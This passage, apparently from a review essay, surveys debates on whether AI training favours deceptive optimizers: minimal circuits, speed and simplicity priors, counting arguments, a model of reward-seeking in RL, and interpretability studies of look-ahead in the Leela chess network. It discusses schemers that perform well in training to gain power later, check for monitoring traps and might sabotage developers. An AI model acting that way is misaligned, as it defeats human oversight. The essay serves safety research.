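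Shah agreed that a table can't cover an infinite set of inputs. He still expected the fastest solution to combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly, because he thought optimizing a fixed objective is very inefficient when the inputs have any reasonable structure. He saw learning as what you do when you don't know enough to write down those heuristics.

This objection is stronger than the one about the lookup table. Suppose a set of shared rules takes 2 million gates, and adapting them to each task takes another 1,000.

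| Number of tasks | Separate answers | Shared rules | General learner | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million gates | 2.1 million | 10 million | Separate answers |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 3 million | 10 million | Shared rules |
| 5,000 | 50 million | 7 million | 10 million | Shared rules |
| 20,000 | 200 million | 22 million | 10 million | General learner |

With these numbers, the learner is the smallest only when there are more than 8,000 tasks. If the adaptation took no extra gates, the learner would never be the smallest. Hubinger's argument shows only that the smallest circuit for a varied enough set of tasks isn't a table, but his assumption also requires learning to be smaller than every other compact method.

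Vendrov's argument about how much computation search takes also counts against this assumption, although he thought Hubinger was using "search" in a broader sense than his own. Vendrov thought one could probably construct a similar reduction for gradient descent's bias toward weights with a small norm, and that the disagreement would again be about the assumption.

### Size, depth and running time

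A circuit's size, its depth and a program's running time are three different quantities. Part of the disagreement between Shah and Hubinger came from treating the smallest circuit as the fastest solution. Christiano had also done this when he wrote that he suspected the fastest way to solve a problem doesn't involve daemons.

The 3,996-gate circuit for checking whether an odd number of 1,000 inputs are 1 has a depth of 2,997 if its 999 units form a chain, because a signal may have to pass through three gates in each unit. Arranging the same units like a knockout tournament reduces the depth to 30, because a signal passes through at most ten units. When all the gates in a layer operate at once, this arrangement produces the output about 100 times faster.

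A program can also skip work that a circuit can't. It can look up one table entry and ignore the rest, whereas a circuit includes gates for every entry. In a hypothetical case with 2,000 tasks, each stored policy has 10,000 gates and a depth of 100, and the 10-million-gate learner makes 1,000 adjustments one after another.

| Criterion | Stored policies | Learner | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gates | 20 million | 10 million | Learner |
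| Depth | About 120 | At least 1,000 | Stored policies |
| Steps for a program that can skip unused parts | About 10,000 | 10 million | Stored policies |

The learner has an advantage here only in the number of gates. Shah's objection is therefore very strong if the goal is to minimise steps, and weaker if it is to minimise gates. In a later discussion of the reduction, one commenter agreed that a lookup table is always faster than learning if a program can freely skip the parts it doesn't need. The commenter described minimal circuits as one rather extreme compromise between length and speed.

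Shah had at first defended treating the smallest circuit and the fastest program as similar. He argued that one can build a machine that runs circuits by simulating one gate at a time. On that machine, running time is proportional to the number of gates, so the fastest input is the smallest circuit. He later withdrew the argument because such a machine can exist without being typical, and he accepted Hubinger's point that the two should generally differ.

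Depth is a poor guide to whether a circuit searches, though the 2019 conjecture includes it. A circuit can evaluate a million candidates in parallel and find the best in 20 rounds of comparisons, so even a large search can be shallow. Memorizing can also be shallow, since any yes-or-no function of 100 input bits has a circuit with a depth of at most 108, though it may need an astronomical number of gates. A preference for low depth alone therefore gives no clear reason to expect either search or memorizing.

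### Whether the preference for small circuits is to blame

Christiano originally suspected that minimal circuits are free of daemons, but later called Hubinger's argument against this reasonably convincing. Hubinger argued that a minimal circuit may do its own learning and so produce a deceptive optimizer. But he argued only that suitable tasks plausibly exist, and didn't prove for any particular task that its minimal circuit learns or that the learning goes wrong. He also noted that the result doesn't straightforwardly carry over to real machine-learning systems.

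The reduction continued to influence work on penalties for computation. Hubinger repeated it in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) as a limit on such penalties. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review from that December, used it to rebut the hope that penalizing computation would eliminate the extra thinking that deception requires.

Christiano replaced his question with a narrower one, whether the search for small circuits can itself be responsible for deception or the cause is always something else, such as an agent in the data or a learning process inside the circuit. The counterexamples and the reduction don't resolve this. In Kosoy's game, the opponent sets the trap. In the reduction, the inner learner finds the deceptive model, perhaps because it prefers simple programs to small circuits.

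Christiano saw some hope that, if a preference for small circuits never causes deception, penalizing computation at every level, including inside any optimizer the system learns, could prevent it. The obstacle, which Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee", is that the penalty would have to make the outer circuit look only for small circuits, and those circuits would have to do the same if they learned anything. Hubinger left open what kind of objective could achieve this.

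## Whether penalties on speed and length together would prevent deception

Counting gates penalizes length and computation in a fixed ratio, because each extra gate adds to both the circuit's description and the work it does. Other proposals penalize a program's length and its running time separately, so designers can choose the balance. They hope to avoid the weaknesses of both extremes, since the shortest programs may be deceptive and the fastest may only memorize.

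### The argument that short programs deceive

In Solomonoff induction, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, but running time has no effect, so a very short program can have a high weight even if it simulates a whole universe from its physical laws. Christiano argued that some of these universes would contain intelligent beings who could work out that people elsewhere make decisions using Solomonoff induction. These beings could then make part of their universe match those people's data exactly, until it was time for a prediction they wanted to influence. Mark Xu developed the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

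The argument works only if the beings' program is about as short as an honest one. Suppose the laws of either universe take 500 bits to specify, and our universe contains about a trillion (2^40) camera feeds. An honest program also has to specify which feed it is predicting, which takes another 40 bits, for a total of 540. The beings copy only the million (2^20) feeds that guide important decisions. Selecting one of their copies takes 20 bits, and describing where they keep the copies might take 10 more, for a total of 530. Their program would then be 10 bits shorter than the honest one and have 1,024 times its weight. If describing where the copies are took 30 bits, the honest program would have more weight.

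Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical, gave the argument some credence in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction does not account for having to run on a computer inside the universe it predicts. Wyeth thinks this mistake might make such an attack possible, though he still has many reservations.

The main reply is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. A commenter on Wyeth's essay pointed out that any real system would use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply, and expected the argument to fail if someone tried to formalize it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives another reason not to rely on the ideal version, arguing that two defenses of it are in tension. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection that it can't be computed by pointing to approximations, and the objection that it depends on a choice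 of programming language by pointing out that the predictions from different choices converge with more data.

A deceptive trained network may be shorter than an honest one just because it can store a simpler objective than the one its designers want. The argument for trained networks therefore doesn't depend on simulated universes.

### What a pure speed penalty loses

If only speed matters, the best program may be a table of the training answers, which is useless for new inputs. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives a less extreme example of a program that learns to predict spheres bouncing in a box. During training, the spheres mostly collide with their close neighbours.

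A short program would check every pair of spheres for collisions. With 1,000 spheres, that takes 499,500 checks at each step. If each sphere has six neighbours, a program that checks only neighbouring pairs needs 3,000 checks. This program is about 166 times faster and just as accurate in training, but once the spheres mix, it lets some of them pass through each other.

More varied training would help, because a program that ignored distant pairs would start making mistakes. A more realistic measure of speed would also help. One commenter observed that a large table takes up space, which signals need time to cross. In three dimensions, the time to reach an entry grows at least as fast as the cube root of the table's size. For example, a table with a billion entries is about 1,000 units across.

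Hubinger also cited double descent, an experimental pattern in which networks just large enough to fit their training data do worse on new data than smaller or larger ones. Choosing the smallest network that fits the data would give a network of exactly that size. A commenter objected that these experiments vary the network's width, which has little effect on how long the network takes to run.

### Scoring length and time together

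The term "speed prior" comes from Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, although his rule also penalizes length. Roughly, it divides a program's weight by its running time. A general form of the rule is:

score = length in bits + k × log2(running time in steps)

The program with the lowest score is selected. Schmidhuber's version roughly corresponds to k = 1, so doubling the running time raises the score as much as adding one bit to the program.

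*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (April 2022) compares three programs that use the same planning routine. The honest program stores a description of the training objective and pursues it. The second does the same, but first checks whether it has left training and, if it has, pursues a different, simpler objective. The third stores only the simpler objective, and on every run it works out that it needs to pass training and what training rewards.

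Suppose the shared routine and background knowledge take 10,000 bits, the training objective 300, the simple objective 20 and the check 80. The third program also needs 30 bits to connect its current task to its plans for the outside world.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10,300 | 1,000,000 | 10,320 | 20,266 |
| Deceptive, with a check | 10,400 | 1,010,000 | 10,420 | 20,373 |
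| Deceptive, reasoning afresh | 10,050 | 2,000,000 | 10,071 | 20,516 |

The program with the check loses to the honest one whatever the weights, because it is both longer and slower. The weights matter only for the program that reasons afresh, which is 250 bits shorter than the honest program but takes twice as long to run. It wins if k is below 250.

The form of the penalty matters as well. The essay weighs the number of steps, rather than its logarithm, against bits, so the honest program's million-step saving outweighs its 250 extra bits as long as one bit is penalized less than 4,000 steps.

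The essay argues that a suitable balance between the two penalties exists from an intuition its author called vague: storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, because rediscovery means considering several wrong answers first. Hubinger objected to such proposals that knowing some speed prior works is little comfort if we can't find it. Penalizing circuit size leaves no weight to choose, since the balance between speed and length is built in, but he saw no particular reason why that balance should be the right one.

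A commenter suggested a fourth program, which checks whether it has left training and, if it hasn't, works out what people want instead of storing it. This program could be shorter than the honest one if the training objective is complicated. The author answered that an honest program could also work out what people want and then do it, without the check or the second objective. The commenter agreed that the deceptive version would be either slower or more complex.

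Another objection was that the comparison assumes a shared planning routine with small, swappable goals, and nobody knows how to get gradient descent to produce a planner like that. The author replied that the routine was a simplification, and that if each goal came with its own heuristics, a program with two goals would be at an even greater disadvantage.

"Honest" here means only that the program pursues whatever stored objective worked in training, which may still lead it astray in new conditions. One commenter imagined an agent that guards diamonds, learns that its trainers judge it through cameras, and fools the cameras. The author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this case, because the agent isn't hiding a second objective.

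### Applying the penalty in training

The essay proposes putting the idea into practice by letting a network run several times before it answers. Training would start with few runs and add more until the network performed well. If each run provides 100,000 steps, the honest program in the table first fits at 10 runs and the deceptive program that reasons afresh at 20, so training would find the honest one first. If developers added 20 runs at a time, both programs would first fit at the same point, and a preference for short programs would favour the deceptive one. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* argues that the increases probably could not be small enough in practice, and that the method would probably be too expensive to compete with ordinary training.

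Paul Colognese, in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (July 2022), recommends penalizing average rather than maximum running time. Suppose nine easy tasks need 100 steps each and one hard task needs 1,000. A deceptive program could use 300 extra steps on every easy task without raising its maximum above 1,000, but its average would rise from 190 to 460.

One way to penalize average computation time is to let a network answer from any of its layers and reward it for answering early. A program that was already deceptive could delay some key step until the later layers, which would give it more time to compute. Colognese also warned that a strong speed penalty favours memorization, and suggested testing candidates on new kinds of input during training.

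Memory is a more serious problem. A deceptive program could work out once that it should do well in training, store the conclusion, and look it up afterwards. If it stores the conclusion in its parameters, it saves time but becomes longer. In the example, the program that reasons afresh would become longer than the honest one if it stored the 300-bit training objective. But if a deceptive program can store the conclusion between tasks in a separate memory that the length penalty doesn't count, it avoids most of both penalties.

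### Programs that search for other programs

Mixed penalties also face Hubinger's forwarding problem, because a penalty on one program doesn't carry over to the programs it finds and runs. Suppose a program tests 1,000 candidates for 10,000 steps each, then runs the best one for another 10,000. Finding a candidate that runs in half the time would save only 5,000 steps in the final run, while testing one fewer candidate would save 10,000. The penalty therefore favors stopping the search early, and the first adequate candidate found may be short and deceptive.

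A simplicity prior has a similar problem, as Hubinger noted, since the simplest search procedure needn't look for the simplest programs.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several attempts by James Lucassen to find a prior that does carry over to inner searches. He first studied dovetailing, a search that runs the first program on a list for one step, then the first two for one step each, and so on, until one of them solves the task. If the list starts with the shortest programs, the search favours programs that are both short and fast, and how quickly it adds programs sets the balance between the two. Lucassen looked for a balance under which the best dovetailing search would use that same balance. He didn't find one, partly because tiny changes to the balance can greatly change the length of its description. For example, a ratio of 50 to 100 simplifies to 1 to 2,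 but 51 to 100 doesn't simplify.

He also considered circuits in which each gate can send its output to only one place. Different tasks then can't share gates, so if any task's part of the circuit is larger than necessary, the whole circuit is too. This seems to solve the forwarding problem, but the circuit has to recompute every intermediate result it uses more than once. An ordinary circuit of 4,092 gates can check whether an odd number of 1,024 inputs are 1. Removing the sharing from the knockout-tournament version of that circuit raises the count to about 1.4 million.

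A third idea was to make the search visible. The model would either answer a task itself or openly write another program to do so, and the penalty on running time would apply only to whichever program gave the answer. But if the model sees the task before writing the program, it can work out the answer without a time penalty and write a program that just prints it. If it doesn't see the task, it has little basis for choosing a suitable program.

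The review itself proposes measuring how long the final program runs inside the model and penalizing only that time. This method would train altered copies of the model to stop earlier and earlier, until their answers showed where the final program began. For a final program of 10,000 steps, this could take about 14 extra training processes each time the penalty was calculated. The review presents the method as a theoretical example and acknowledges that it would require far too much computation. The method would also fail if the model interleaved several programs, as dovetailing does.

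### How much extra reasoning deception needs

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the disadvantages on both sides. He defines a schemer as a model that does well in training in order to gain power later. It has to work out that this is a good strategy, then keep checking whether it is time to act. He thinks working out the strategy may be easy, but the checking could take a lot of reasoning if people monitor the model closely and set traps for it. Sabotaging its developers' work without getting caught would take still more reasoning, though a schemer could choose not to do this.

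Carlsmith's rough calculation covers only the first step. If a network does up to 10,000 steps in sequence and the decision takes ten, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task. Storing a concept such as "honesty" might take at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith finds it strange to expect the smaller saving in parameters to outweigh the larger increase in computation. He cautions that the estimate may not hold for models that have memory or can do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task.

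The result depends on comparing percentages. Under the scoring rule with k = 1, running for 0.1% longer adds only about 0.0014 bits. Leaving out the concept would save a millionth of a trillion parameters, which is a million bits at one bit per parameter. Even a saving of 100 parameters, a figure Carlsmith mentions from other rough calculations, would easily favour the schemer. His conclusion therefore holds only if training penalizes computation much more heavily than Schmidhuber's rule does.

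Developers could put scheming at a greater disadvantage by giving models less time or making traps harder to recognize, but Carlsmith notes that some of these measures come close to using less capable models. He also suspects that the differences in speed and simplicity are both negligible compared with choices such as when to stop training. Either difference could decide the outcome only if training optimized strongly enough for a difference of 0.1% or less to matter.

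## Which solutions gradient descent prefers

What training prefers, and how strongly, determines whether a tiny saving in length or time can decide what it produces. The compression argument assumes that training prefers short descriptions, while Vendrov thinks it prefers weights with a small norm. Wentworth argues from volume, or how many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Gradient descent must also be able to reach a solution in small steps. These preferences can favour different networks.

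### Length, norm, volume and reachability

A preference for short descriptions favours search where a short procedure replaces many stored answers, but the length of a description depends on the measure. Hubinger imagines rewriting a network's algorithm in a language such as Python and measuring the code. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network itself uses, because this requires no choice of language and because a network can use any parameters it saves to earn more reward. Search looks simpler on Hubinger's measure, because Python programs can loop and many networks can't.

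The norm of a network's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a network receives 100 copies of a number and has to output that number. It could give one copy a weight of 1 and ignore the others, for a norm of 1, or give every copy a weight of 0.01, for a norm of 0.1. The first solution uses fewer nonzero parameters, but the second has a smaller norm. Gradient descent starting with all weights at zero finds the second solution, because it adjusts all the weights equally.

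It is hard to say whether a small norm favours search. A search often has to choose between candidates with nearly equal scores, and a network generally needs large weights to turn a small difference into a definite choice. A table of stored answers generally needs large weights too, to give different answers to similar inputs. A small norm therefore probably favours smooth rules over both search and stored answers.

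Volume favours search when search leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters that can each be 0 or 1. If a planner requires particular values for 400 of them, 2^600 settings produce it. If a set of habits requires particular values for 500, only 2^500 settings produce the habits, so a random setting is 2^100 times as likely to give the planner.

Whether gradient descent reaches a solution can depend on where it starts as well as on the solution's volume. Gyges gives an example from biology in *Counting Arguments and AI*. The protein that lets the eye detect green is very unlikely to arise from scratch, but evolution can get it fairly easily by modifying the one for red, which is about 96% similar. By this standard, search is easy to reach only if its parts are useful before the whole procedure works.

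### Simple functions in small networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied whether simple functions take up more volume in parameter space than complex ones. They used a very small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be set in 128 ways, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible functions. The researchers set the parameters at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

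If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39, and the same one would almost never appear twice. Instead, a simple formula fitted the counts well:

probability of the r-th most common function = 1 / (r × ln(2^128))

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89. The formula implies that probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion samples can directly confirm only about ten of those orders. All the common functions were simple, as measured by how well their lists of answers compress. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sampled the labels that a four-layer image network gave to 1,000 photographs.

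These networks were random, and applying the result to trained networks relies on an informal assumption that training picks almost evenly among the parameter settings that fit the data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the link between random and trained networks by varying the strength of the bias toward simple functions. In one type of network, this bias weakens when the initial random weights are more widely spread. The researchers trained strongly and weakly biased versions on 64 of the 128 inputs, each from 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the other 64.

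Both versions fit the training data perfectly. On simple targets, the weakly biased network made many more mistakes than the other on the remaining inputs, and on very complex targets both did badly. The researchers also combined the random networks' biases with the training data to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. These predictions were fairly accurate, even though the method didn't model gradient descent.

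The bias toward simple functions has to be strong because there are so many complex ones. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and in the strongly biased network each has a probability of roughly 2^−K, so every level of complexity is about equally likely overall. If the probability of each were 2^−0.8K instead, functions of complexity 100 would together be 65,536 times as likely as those of complexity 20. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but that was not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

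These results are good evidence that small networks favour simple functions, but they provide little evidence about search. The experiments classify a network by its answers, so a planner and a lookup table that give the same answers count as the same function. The complexity measure is also based on repeated patterns, so it can rate answers as complex even when a short program produces them. A program for the digits of pi produces output with no visible pattern, and a search through chess moves might too.

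Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with the size of the smallest logical expression for it, which is a kind of circuit size. With only 128 inputs, functions that are short to describe also tend to need little computation. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether training favors short descriptions or little computation when the two conflict, as they do in the dispute between Wentworth and Vendrov.

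### Effective complexity and larger models

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity by volume. It applies to models such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can do the same thing. Its learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as we demand a loss (error score) closer to the minimum. Leaving out a logarithmic factor:

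volume of settings within ε of the lowest loss ≈ constant × ε^λ

For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a circle with an area of about 0.0003, and λ is 1. If the loss is only a², b can take any value, so the settings below the same threshold form a strip with an area of 0.04, and λ is 1/2. Both models have two parameters, but the second is effectively simpler because b doesn't affect its loss.

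For a large number n of training examples, a Bayesian learner approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of:

n × average loss + λ × ln(n)

Suppose a planner's average loss is 0.01 lower than that of a set of habits, but its λ is 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, the planner's accuracy advantage is 10 and its complexity penalty is 69, so the formula favors the habits. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is 92, so the formula favors the planner. More data could therefore shift the preference from habits to search, if search is more accurate and effectively more complex. The theory doesn't establish that search is either, and the formula describes Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent.

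The effect of network size on the preference for simplicity is also uncertain. One commenter in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argued that larger networks are more biased towards simplicity, because they have room for short algorithms that take more computation. This would make search more likely as networks grow. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected that adding parameters would change the probabilities of functions little, once a network can express all the functions in question. Both could be right, since a larger network can express functions that a smaller one can't.

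Mingard and colleagues extended their experiments to two standard image datasets, using up to 5,000 training images, and saw a similar pattern. They wanted to explain why large networks generalize at all, and didn't claim to explain the differences between networks that already generalize well. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces. A planner and a good set of heuristics both generalize, so which one training produces may depend on those other biases.

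### The dispute over counting

The argument that training will produce schemers often relies on counting. Only a few goals would make a model do well in training because it wants what its designers want, but a model with almost any long-term goal might do well as a means to that goal, which Carlsmith calls training-gaming. If schemers outnumber the other models that do well, training should, other things equal, select a schemer. Hubinger made a related argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, using the number of models of each kind as a rough guide to how simple that kind is.

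Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, February 2024) that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function that gets the 992 right can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others. Almost all such functions are useless on new problems, yet trained networks do learn to add.

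Networks can represent the useless functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training scores but did little better than chance elsewhere. Many had parameters close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which was right 98.5% of the time on new data.

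Belrose and Pope conclude that both counts misuse the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer depends on how we draw the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random.

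Several commenters replied that Belrose and Pope's essay counts functions when it should count programs or parameter settings. One gave the example of a set of points in a straight line. More functions memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere than continue the line. But a great many programs also draw the line, because you can keep adding useless code to the shortest one.

That commenter weights programs as Solomonoff induction does, so each extra bit halves a program's probability. Suppose any program needs 50 bits of basic machinery, a line needs 20 more for its slope and height, and memorizing 20 points needs 200 more, at 10 bits per point. Programs that draw the line then have a total probability of about 2^−70. Programs that memorize the points have a total of about 2^−250, no matter how many different ways they behave elsewhere, because they all need the same 250 bits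 first. This weighting correctly predicts that the program will continue the line.

Under the same measure, schemers are more probable only if their extra reasoning takes fewer bits than the intended goal. This is the same comparison of lengths as in the proposals for speed and length penalties, and the measure does not settle it automatically.

One participant objected that weighting programs by length isn't indifference, and saw no reason why such reasoning would apply to neural networks. The commenter replied that the weights follow from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the argument was meant to expose a mistake in the essay, not to give the real reason for expecting deception. That seems a fair defence, but the case for schemers still lacks a measure shown to describe gradient descent.

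Belrose and Pope's example refutes the idea that training picks evenly among functions. It is much weaker evidence against schemers, because a schemer would also generalize, adding correctly on new problems for as long as that served its goal. Showing that training disfavours schemers would require a known bias against them in particular.

Belrose and Pope suggest one such bias, toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that scheming could succeed. The bias is therefore some reason to expect fewer schemers, though language models already learn to answer very differently when a single word such as "not" is added to a question.

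### Whether there are goals to count

The dispute also depends on what a goal is. In Hubinger's simplified analysis, as Carlsmith describes it, every model has the same knowledge and planning procedure, and only the contents of a "goal slot" differ, so one can count the possible contents. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals explain behaviour in this way "goal realism", and they reject it. They think a goal is just a convenient summary of what a system does. If so, one can only count behaviours, and counting behaviours gives the wrong answer about addition.

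They also doubt that a stored objective would control behaviour even if a network had one. In their example of search with an explicit objective, a hospital system asks a language model for many operation plans, estimates each plan's chance of causing a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system considers a very large number of plans, they expect it to choose one that exploits flaws in the estimate, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because the estimate only reflects features that separated safe plans from risky ones in past cases.

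The example shows that a system can meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer without coherently pursuing a goal, but it doesn't rule out trained systems that do pursue one. A commenter pointed out that people scheme, although it is unclear whether the brain has anything like a goal slot. Anyone arguing that AI systems won't scheme therefore has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people.

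If there is a goal slot, its contents may take very little space. Carlsmith argues that a capable model already has concepts such as "honesty" and only has to point to the one it pursues. If it has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to specify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, choosing the easiest goal to point to saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion, which he considers very small.

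How much a 50-bit saving matters depends on how strongly training favors simpler solutions. If each extra bit halves a solution's probability, as it roughly does for functions in Mingard and colleagues' strongly biased network, saving 50 bits makes a solution about 10^15 times as likely. Their experiments used only 128 inputs, so they can't show that the same rule applies to a pointer inside a large model.

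Carlsmith also notes that if training strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal, although hydrogen never mattered in training. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because they ignore the path training takes through the possible models.

### A model of how reward-seeking spreads

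In reinforcement learning, the path training takes depends heavily on what the model already tends to try. Only strategies that the model tries can earn reward, and those that earn it early become more frequent. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores first.

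*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a similar model to ask when training produces a reward-seeker, which it loosely defines as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. Each attempt at a task either involves such reasoning or relies on "local" skills suited to that task. The expected reward is:

p × reward-seeking skill + (1 − p) × local skill

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, and each skill is the average reward the model earns when it uses that approach. Suppose p is 0.001, the reward-seeking skill is 0.6 and the local skill is 0.3. The expected reward is then 0.3003. Reasoning about reward earns twice as much on average, so training makes it more frequent. But each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and the model uses its local skill in 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If the local skill catches up before reward-seeking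 becomes common, reward-seeking loses its advantage and may stay rare.

Training on many tasks can change the result. If reasoning about reward helps in all of them, practice on one makes it more likely and more effective on the others, whereas a local skill may have to be learned again for each task. *Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins the "critical diversity". In its simulations, each tenfold drop in the initial p raises this number by about the same factor.

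The pattern also appeared when the simulated tasks differed in how closely related they were and how quickly the model could learn them. The author rescaled the distances between tasks in those runs to keep the critical diversity within a convenient range, so the numbers of tasks mean little and only the slopes of the lines are informative. The author also lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that improving at a task in one way never helps the model improve in the other way.

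*Physics of RL* reports that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged in practice without anyone intending it, but its model is a hypothesis that has not been tested experimentally. The author proposes testing it on small language models, where researchers could set the initial frequency of reward-seeking and measure how well each skill transfers.

Even if the mathematics is right, it may apply to more than reward-seeking. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks but isn't reward-seeking, and that a model might gain nothing by reasoning about reward if it still needed the specific skill for each task. Varied training would then favour whatever helps with many tasks, which could be reward-seeking, general-purpose search or a broad set of ordinary skills.

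## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can test predictions about what training favours by taking trained networks apart. In recent years they have looked for search in networks that play chess, push boxes, learn from examples and write verse. Their results are easier to compare if we ask the same four things of each network:

- Does it represent several candidates, such as two routes, or only the one it ends up choosing?
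- Does it score the candidates by a standard that is separate from the candidates themselves?
- Do these representations cause its action?
- Does it choose better when it has more computation?

A network can contain information that it never uses. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. A probe may read a future move from a network's activations even if the network ignores that move when it acts. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the action changes too.

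### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network. It combines a hand-written tree search with a policy network that proposes moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network without the tree search. The network passes a position once through 15 layers and gives every legal move a probability. On its own, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

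The researchers used puzzles with a single winning move and a known best continuation, in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player makes a follow-up move. If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on information about the follow-up. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for this information in the activations for the square where the follow-up would land.

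Their main method, activation patching, works like the swaps between mazes in the maze-solving network. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, and copied the activations for one square in one layer into a run on the original puzzle. If the network then gave the winning move a lower probability, the replaced activations must have held information it needed. They picked alterations that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly give the same answer on both boards.

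In layer 10, patching the follow-up's landing square cut the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the component's other 4,095 numbers together. A probe read the follow-up's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

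This is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, which they say one might call search. A network could follow one promising line, confirm that it works and play it without considering any other.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles that have two good first moves, each of which Leela plays about half the time. If the network compares the two lines, disrupting its information about one line's follow-up should make the other line's first move more likely. This often happened, which is good evidence that Leela considers at least two candidate moves.

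Cruz also looked further ahead, using a probe to read the player's fourth move. The probe's accuracy was low, but higher than on an untrained network. The component that carries information back from the follow-up also carries it back from later moves when the landing squares form a similar pattern. We would expect a general look-ahead procedure to reuse steps like this, but Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

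In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's policy network would output if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer, but a later layer replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the earlier tests on them. Look-ahead seemed to be working normally, and a probe could read the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

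The late layers seem to shift the network toward safe moves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line gives up material, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers adjusted the activations just before the final layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The adjusted network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the adjustment may make the network take more risks in general, as well as stopping the late layers from discarding answers.

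Leela has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the positions after the correct move and after the move the network chose. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimate was higher after the correct move. The network can therefore evaluate these positions well when given them as input, but it doesn't choose its move by applying that evaluation to each candidate, which counts against the simplest picture of internal search.

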